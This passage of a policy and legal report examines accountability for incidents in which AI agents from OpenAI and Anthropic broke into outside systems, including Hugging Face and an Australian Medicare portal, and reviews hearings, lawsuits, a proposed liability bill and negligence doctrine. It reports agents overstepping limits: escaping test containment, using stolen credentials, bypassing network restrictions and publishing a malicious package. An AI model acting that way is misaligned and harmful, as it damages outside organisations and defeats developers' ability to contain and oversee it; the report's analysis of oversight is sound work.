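The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but in one way the case is more worrying. The agents in July had instructions to exploit software, and they attacked the wrong target. The agent in June had a research question about health spending, which is the kind of job that ordinary customers give to AI agents every day. (OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of its public models.)

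### The hearing and what followed

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in Sydney before the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI. He began by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that it now thought partial information was better than none. He confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. He agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving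 its agents.

This met Bovens's definition of accountability, at least up to the part about consequences. An elected committee asked questions in public, and a senior executive had to justify a delay. But the committee couldn't fine OpenAI or check the answers against the company's records.

The government had meanwhile ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems and commissioned a "rapid review" of how it handles such incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the rapid review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose own response was part of the problem. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all but withheld the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

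Defence Minister Richard Marles said the unpublished report made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". Nobody outside the government can check that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a break-in that Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated" and that Services Australia learned about from an email. The documents tabled in November are more useful to the public because they show delays by both the government and OpenAI.

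News reports differ on how much the Australian government has decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will make AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. But the recommendation is only that officials "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that companies have no new duty yet. The government has promised a safety regulator that could penalise companies for reporting late, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It is also considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models.

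OpenAI had not been penalized for the breach when the recommendations came out. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story aggregated by HeadTopics.

### Other intrusions

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had also breached three organisations' systems during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

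Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions by their agents. Known incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents take unsanctioned actions, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured this in a trial. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in, so the trial doesn't show how often agents hack outsiders.

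Outside researchers have attributed an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to AI agents, but this is so far unconfirmed. Hugging Face could settle the question in its own case because OpenAI compared evidence with it.

### How the cases do on the four tests

| Case | Can anyone discover the harm? | Can they trace it? | Is there a standard? | Can someone impose a sanction? |
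| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Yes, the victim noticed within days | To OpenAI a week after the attack ended; harder to trace to particular managers | Hacking laws exist, but nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack | Possibly prosecutors, regulators or a civil court; OpenAI stopped the model itself |
| Medicare portal | Only OpenAI did, after about eight weeks | To OpenAI, through its own email | No duty to report; Australia was still considering whether the breach was illegal | Parliament could question OpenAI but not punish it |
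| Anthropic's intrusions | The public learned of them from Anthropic | To Anthropic, through its own disclosure | As for Hugging Face | As for Hugging Face |

The agents were easier to trace than one might expect from the imaginary case in which 17 copies of an assistant lead to an FBI visit. Large developers keep detailed logs and have reputations to protect, and OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that the agents were theirs. An anonymous person running an agent at home has less reason to come forward, as the attack on the matplotlib maintainer showed.

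The weakest point in holding deployers accountable is discovering intrusions. Hugging Face, a technology company, investigated an attack on its main systems, but Services Australia missed the intrusion despite round-the-clock security monitoring. A small charity or a local council would probably do no better.

### How much the public would know without the companies

The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian committee that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

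The published cases are a poor guide to which company's agents behave worst, because a company that searches less will find less. OpenAI has disclosed a lot partly because it searched so hard. In early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic's statement about Australia also depends on how thoroughly it looked.

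Even with OpenAI's disclosures, the public knows the names of only a few of the more than 100 organisations the company has told about incidents. Some of these organisations may have good reasons to keep quiet, since announcing a security flaw before fixing it invites other attackers.

OpenAI's account has also changed over time. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that, after the first announcement, OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach thinks such corrections are acceptable as long as the company dates them and doesn't alter its claims silently. That seems fair, because a company that waits until it is certain repeats the mistake OpenAI made with Medicare. But accepting later corrections means that a forum that stops asking after the first statement will probably get an incomplete answer.

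### The companies' defence

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an unintended result of testing done to make its models safer. A developer that never tests a model at full strength can't know what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI also argues that the protections in its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe, and that it never meant to release the research model.

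Those are decent reasons to run the test, but they don't explain why OpenAI restarted it two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The other safeguards were off, so safety depended on containment, which OpenAI had just seen fail. The defence also doesn't fit the Medicare case well, because that agent was answering a research question and nobody was measuring its hacking skills.

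OpenAI cooperated with its victims once it knew who they were. It worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and reported the vulnerabilities to the software's maker. It has since tightened network access, promised to monitor the agents' reasoning more closely and begun handling incidents through a single process. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

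The companies also stopped some of their work:

- OpenAI shut down the known workloads of the research model's family by 23 July and stopped all training of the model on 25 July. Four days later it found another version still running.
- In August OpenAI paused part of its training of newer models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
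- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions again. The company then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The pauses were more than symbolic, because the companies lost time in a competitive market. But each company decided what to stop and for how long, and the September incident shows that OpenAI's first round of fixes wasn't enough. An outside body with the power to approve a restart might have asked for more evidence in August.

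Companies also have a reason not to disclose breaches voluntarily. OpenAI faced harsh public questioning after it reported the Medicare breach, whereas it would probably have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. That would help, but if companies have to report only what they find, they can still benefit from not looking. Australia's plan would make developers responsible for detecting incidents as well as reporting them, according to the news site Arab 48. A regulator could enforce that only if it could inspect the logs or run its own searches, and the Australian Computer Society has already asked where the government will find people qualified to investigate serious AI incidents.

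## Can prosecutors and regulators punish a company for what its agents do?

A person who broke into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did could go to prison in the United States. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, requires prosecutors to prove intent. Consumer protection authorities usually don't have to prove intent, which helps explain why they have acted against AI companies first.

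### What the hacking law requires

Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and recklessly causing damage through such access. The act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and police work, so it mostly restrains companies and private individuals.

| What prosecutors must prove | The attack on Hugging Face |
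| --- | --- |
| The computer is "protected", which covers nearly anything connected to the internet | Clearly true |
| The access was unauthorised | Clearly true, since the agents exploited flaws and used stolen credentials |
| The access yielded information or caused damage | True, since the agents took private code and more credentials |
| The defendant intended the access | Doubtful, because no employee ordered or planned it |
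| The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised | Doubtful, because OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack |

The last requirement comes from Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The offence of reckless damage doesn't cover a company that carelessly lets an agent escape, because the recklessness concerns only the damage, and the defendant must still have intended to get in.

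People who want their software to break into computers can't defend themselves by saying that it acted by itself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He hadn't meant to disable them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had designed the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's staff also wanted their agents to exploit security flaws, but inside a closed environment, and they didn't intend the agents to hack Hugging Face.

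### Can repeated incidents prove knowledge?

On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on OpenAI's incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

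This shows how serious the conduct was, but the case depends on intent, which Ohm's substitution changes. An employee who steals a password can intend to steal it, but the law has no settled way of finding the same intention in software. Ohm accepted that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks a charge might be possible. He argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might, and that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again looks like it is doing so knowingly.

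Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness than for intent. A bus company knows its buses will eventually injure someone, but that doesn't mean it injures people intentionally. Similarly, a developer may be sure that one of its many agents will break in somewhere, yet not know about any particular break-in.

More specific warnings would make a stronger case. In May, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents were using other people's Hugging Face login tokens. If a manager knew this and let the same runs continue unchanged, a prosecutor could argue that the manager had accepted further unauthorised access to Hugging Face. But those were training runs, whereas the July attack came from security tests.

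Courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That doesn't seem to fit the staff who responded to the alarm of 27 June, since they investigated it but misjudged what they found.

### Whose intent counts as the company's?

US law makes it fairly easy to convict a company once an employee has committed a crime. Since the Supreme Court's *New York Central* decision in 1909, federal courts have treated an employee's acts and intentions as the company's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. The company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the act. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a model's test score, OpenAI would probably have been guilty too.

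But this doctrine requires a guilty employee. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The law firm points out that this hurts companies that blame their software. It doesn't supply the missing intent, though, so a company may have to pay for damage its software causes without having committed a crime that requires intent.

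Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents' message board and others had dealt with the escapes, so combining their knowledge would help with the problem of many hands. But courts are more reluctant to construct an intention from what different employees knew. Even combined, the teams' knowledge shows only that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, not that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

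A bolder court could treat the AI agent like an employee and use its recorded reasoning as evidence of intent. The argument for this is that a company that replaces staff with agents would otherwise also remove the people whose crimes a court could attribute to it. But the court would have to decide that a model can have intent, and a model's written reasoning may not describe what caused its actions. Congress could more simply make it a crime to run a dangerous agent recklessly.

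There is no public sign that federal prosecutors have charged an AI company over any of the intrusions.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can't bring criminal charges, but it can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices without proving that they meant harm. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

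Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI told customers that it tested its models under strict controls, the FTC could compare that statement with the internal alerts. An unfairness case would be harder because the main victim was another company, and one of the models wasn't on sale. The FTC would need to find injured consumers, perhaps people whose private data the agents copied into public datasets.

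On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. The investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 15 October, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the civil subpoenas to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

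Each FTC subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. These powers give it much more leverage than the outside researchers OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack. If a company withholds records, the FTC can ask a court to order their release.

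The FTC's sanctions are weaker than its powers of investigation. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. An order to keep test environments closed would at least give the agency a definite standard to enforce later.

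It is uncertain how far the FTC will go. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. That would cover the Hugging Face incident but not the Medicare portal incident, because the agent in the latter was researching medical spending. Ferguson also sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's judgement, is more concerned with US industry leadership than with regulation.

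### What state attorneys general have done

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and don't need the FTC's permission. Several have sued OpenAI, though not always over hacking.

| State | Action | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | Civil suit on 1 June; request for a temporary injunction in late September | ChatGPT's safety and marketing; the injunction request also cites the hacks |
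| Eight states | Consumer protection claims in October | Harm to ChatGPT's users, including children |
| California | Subpoena in October; civil suit on 16 November | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving agents |

Florida has made the most far-reaching request. Attorney General James Uthmeier wants a temporary court order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). He also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. If a judge agreed, a state court would be restricting models before they caused harm, but a temporary order that broad seems unlikely in a case that began with complaints about a chatbot.

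Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. State officials allege that the man asked ChatGPT about weapons and crowded places (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). A prosecution would therefore concern a chatbot's answers to a person rather than a break-in by an agent.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests this question more directly. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

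IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, the first under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If he relies on California's hacking law for the allegation about access, he will again face the problem of intent, because that law covers only knowing access. The allegation about misleading statements doesn't raise this problem. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls with constant oversight.

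The second claim is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The known intrusions mostly affected particular organisations, so Bonta also relies on the harm they could have caused. He argues that this risk outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can answer that tests of dangerous abilities protect the public, but it would have to show why running them in an environment that failed to contain them was worth the risk.

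Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. He cites 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If each incident were one violation, the total would be only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. An order to change its testing or give up profits from risky practices would probably affect OpenAI more than the minimum penalties.

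OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies' incidents don't excuse OpenAI's. But the figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office, which gives other companies one more reason not to look for incidents of their own. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

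### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced a bill that would fill the gap in the CFAA. According to MeriTalk, it has three main parts:

- An operator (the person or company that runs an agent) would be liable under parts of the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.
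- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

The operator rule removes the need to prove that someone wanted the agent to break in. But software can't be reckless in the legal sense, because it can't knowingly take a risk. If the final wording attributed recklessness to the agent, defence lawyers could argue that the rule never applies. Hawley avoided this problem when he said that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports.

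The developer rule goes further, because "had reason to know" covers a developer that should have realised its agent could hack but didn't. A developer therefore couldn't protect itself by declining to test the model.

Suppose the bill had become law before the incidents in the table. In the third case, which is invented, the hospital from earlier in the report runs an agent to tidy its records, and the agent uses a password it finds online to enter an insurer's system.

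| Intrusion | Under the present CFAA | Under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | No employee intended the access | OpenAI knew the agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. It restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, which is evidence of recklessness and weak safeguards |
| Medicare portal | No employee intended the access | Harder, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. But OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and this one lacked the safeguards of its public models |
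| The insurer's system | Nobody at the hospital intended the access | The hospital is liable only if it took a known risk, for example by ignoring a warning. The developer may be liable if it left out reasonable safeguards |

In all three cases, lawyers would argue about what OpenAI or the hospital knew and did beforehand, whereas today they have to look for someone who wanted the break-in. That is an improvement, because the internal alerts and the decision to restart the test would become central evidence. Prosecutors couldn't use the bill to punish anyone for the July attack, since the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

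Deciding what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard would still be hard. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them closely, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A jury might have to decide whether this monitoring was enough. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI, recommended preserving agents' recorded reasoning, which a jury could then examine.

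Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Under the present CFAA, a person who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes at least $5,000 of loss can get up to five years for a first offence. If the same scale applied to reckless operators, it could frighten executives. A company can't go to prison, and the general federal maximum fine for an organisation convicted of a felony is either twice the gain or loss from the crime or $500,000, which is less than OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its logs.

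### The case against the bill

Republican senators at the hearing mostly worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States had to keep innovating, and Rick Scott of Florida stressed that it had to stay competitive. American prosecutors would also find it much harder to punish a Chinese developer than an American one, so the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage.

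Hawley answers that companies would take more care over training if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did. He also compares agents to other products, whose makers have to pay for the harm that faults cause. The China objection would be stronger against a bill that limited how capable models could be. This bill concerns hacking, and agents that attack American companies and government websites don't obviously help the United States compete.

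A more practical concern is that criminal liability would discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, since a test that shows a model can hack also proves that the developer knew. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the incentive to avoid testing, but prosecutors can still prove what a company recorded in its own files more easily than what it should have discovered. Congress could protect companies that test carefully, contain the model and report escapes quickly. It would be a mistake to protect a company just for calling its work a safety test, since OpenAI could have said that about the run it restarted in July.

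It is also harsh to imprison someone for failing to act on something they only had reason to know. Congress has gone further before, though. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. Without proof of intent, a small fine is easier to defend than a long prison sentence.

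Bailey objects that laws like the CFAA should be technology-neutral, so he isn't sure that rewriting the act for AI agents would help. A law that defines "AI agent" too narrowly could miss the next kind of software. Congress could avoid this by covering anyone who recklessly runs software capable of entering other people's computers without permission. That rule would apply to both a language model and a self-spreading program like Morris's, but it might also cover people who use ordinary security tools unless Congress defined recklessness carefully.

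### Prospects in the new Congress

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and the bill was still pending in November. Unless it passes by 3 January 2027, Hawley and Murphy will have to introduce it again. Both senators' terms run until 2031.

Murphy will then be in the majority, and Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee. Having a sponsor from each party should help, especially in getting the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. But Democrats at the hearing focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, so they may prioritize those over a liability bill. Andy Kim of New Jersey said voluntary commitments weren't enough, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut dismissed the "morally binding" pledge that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before.

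The bill's biggest obstacle is President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto it. Hawley has persuaded few Republicans to break with Trump. A duty to report incidents may have a better chance, since Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about one and several senators wanted more public reporting. Prosecutors would then learn about more intrusions, but they would still have to prove intent under the current CFAA.

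## Can an injured person sue?

Someone who sues an AI company for compensation usually has to show only that the company was probably careless or probably sold a defective product, while a prosecutor who uses the federal hacking law against the company has to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A military is much harder to sue than a company, because the state largely decides when people may take it to court.

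### Was the company careless?

Suppose the hospital's AI agent loses the record of a woman's penicillin allergy when it merges her file with another patient's. A doctor then prescribes her penicillin, and she spends a month in intensive care. To win a negligence claim, she has to prove four things.

| Element | What she has to show | How the agent complicates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The defendant owed her reasonable care | Clear for her hospital, less clear for a developer she never dealt with |
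| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable organisation would have | Nobody has settled how much testing or supervision an agent needs |
| Causation | Proper care would probably have prevented the injury, and this kind of injury was foreseeable | The log may show the merge but not why the model made it |
| Damage | She suffered a loss that the law compensates | Simple for a physical injury, harder for a purely financial loss |

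Unpredictability is a weaker excuse in a civil suit than in a criminal case. Courts mostly ask whether a careful company could have foreseen this general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A hospital that lets an erratic agent edit files can foresee errors in some patient's record, even if it can't know whose. California's attorney general makes a similar argument in his suit against OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

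Cases are harder to judge when an agent does something new, as one did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal while researching medical spending. A court might find even this break-in foreseeable to OpenAI, because its staff knew of earlier escapes. An ordinary business that gave an agent the same task in June would have had a much better excuse, though that excuse gets weaker with every incident that becomes public.

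A court has rejected the idea that releasing a model that makes mistakes is negligent in itself. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the host couldn't identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken but OpenAI hadn't. The journalist who received the accusation also didn't believe it. The patient is in a stronger position, because the agent changed her file before anyone had a chance to question the change.

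A negligence claim might be less useful to Hugging Face than to the patient. Courts often refuse to make a defendant compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. The federal and Californian hacking laws let a computer's owner sue, but the owner would again face the problem of proving what the company knew or intended.

### Is a model a defective product?

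Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. US law recognises three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defects**, where one unit departs from the design, like a bottle with a crack in it. This hardly fits a language model, because every copy is the same and a bad answer comes from the same design as a good one.
- **Inadequate warnings.** Developers constantly warn that models make mistakes, but a general warning doesn't tell the hospital that this agent confuses patients who share a name.
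- **Design defects.** In many states the claimant has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

The patient couldn't describe a better way to train the model, and the developer's engineers might not be able to either. But the product also includes the software around the model, so the patient could propose a screen that asks a nurse to confirm each merge, an alternative design that a jury can understand. The claim is easier still in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants when only the developer has the test results.

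Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answers are like those ideas.

The argument failed, at least at an early stage, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother in Florida sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. An agent that edits records is easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is, because the complaint concerns what the agent did rather than an idea it expressed.

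Juries can also divide the blame between a machine's user and its manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a driver had switched on Tesla's Autopilot and was reaching for his dropped phone when the car killed a young woman. The jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly as punishment. The driver's carelessness didn't free Tesla from liability, which matters for any system whose maker relies on a human to supervise it.

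More cases are coming. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings both strict product liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes similar claims by a woman suing as Jane Doe, who also wants an order to stop ChatGPT from producing psychological analyses of identifiable people. These suits concern conversations, so they may not settle much about agents. A further problem is that product liability mainly covers products on the market, and OpenAI had never sold the research model that helped attack Hugging Face.

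A new EU directive will make European law clearer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Skipping a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, B must be less than L times the reduction in P.

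Suppose a company could pay people $2 million a year to review its agent's actions before they take effect. The review would cut the agent's chance of causing a $100 million loss to other people from 4% a year to 1%.

| | No review | Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | 4% × $100 million = $4 million | 1% × $100 million = $1 million |
| Cost of review | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $4 million | $3 million |

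The review prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so leaving it out is careless.

But the answer depends heavily on the two percentages. A $2 million review is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly risk of a $100 million loss by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose the company's expert testifies that the review would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. By that estimate, it would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, and the company was right to skip it. It is hard to tell from experience which expert is right. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, it would take about 75 loss-free years of comparable use to rule out a yearly risk above 4%, and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

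The claimant has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty mostly helps the company, even one that never tried to measure the risk. Courts can partly address this by looking at what other companies do, though following common practice isn't always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them. Courts can also look at warnings, which can show that a risk has gone up without showing exactly how large it is. OpenAI had such a warning on 5 July, when its agents took over an internal service.

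Uncertainty also matters less when the precaution is cheap. If giving the agent read-only access costs $10,000, it pays for itself if it cuts the risk of the $100 million loss by at least a hundredth of a percentage point. A jury can be confident that it does without knowing whether the original risk was 1% or 10%.

Even with good estimates, the injured person may lose, because she also has to prove causation. If the review cuts the risk from 4% to 1%, it would have prevented three out of four losses, so it would probably have prevented hers. Suppose a cheaper review costs $1 million and cuts the risk from 4% to 2.5%. It prevents $1.5 million of expected harm, more than it costs, so leaving it out is also careless. But it would have prevented only 37.5% of losses, so she loses unless she has more evidence that it would probably have prevented hers. A company could therefore leave out many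 useful precautions of this kind without ever paying damages.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

The calculation assumes that the company can pay. A start-up with $20 million in assets can't lose more than $20 million, however much damage its agent does. The review saves its owners only $600,000 in expected losses (3% × $20 million) but costs $2 million. The start-up will therefore skip the review unless something other than liability makes it careful. With these numbers, only a company with more than about $67 million at stake has a financial reason to pay for the review.

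The usual proposal is compulsory insurance, as for cars. If the start-up has to carry $100 million of cover, a fair premium is about $4 million a year without the review and $1 million with it. Spending $2 million on the review then saves the start-up $3 million in premiums. The victims also get paid. An insurer can demand logs and tests before it offers cover and refuse to renew a policy after a bad incident, so it can put pressure on a deployer that no regulator is watching.

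But the insurer needs the same percentages that the experts in court couldn't agree on. If it can't tell a careful company from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and companies will lose that reason to pay for the review. Thousands of customers may also use the same model, so one flaw could cause losses for all of them at once, whereas car accidents are mostly independent. Some insurers have already asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If insurers do exclude it, a law that required insurance could shut companies out of the market, which may be reasonable for the most dangerous uses but not for a hospital with duplicate files.

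The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of nuclear reactors in the United States to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. In exchange, the act limits their total liability. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money, but the limit would again leave companies with too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

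### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but it indicated that it wouldn't sue, and in September the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided that "somebody" should sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 29 September 2026.

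LASST relies on two California laws. Generally, only the owner or lessee of a computer can sue under the state's anti-hacking law. The Unfair Competition Law lets other people sue over unlawful business practices, so LASST uses the alleged hacking offence to argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful. LASST also calls the practices unfair, saying OpenAI leaves others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

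The group alleges that OpenAI's agents knew what they were doing, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and given the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January, that rules out the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law is an important change, but LASST still has to show knowledge, and OpenAI can still dispute what was foreseeable and what caused the attack.

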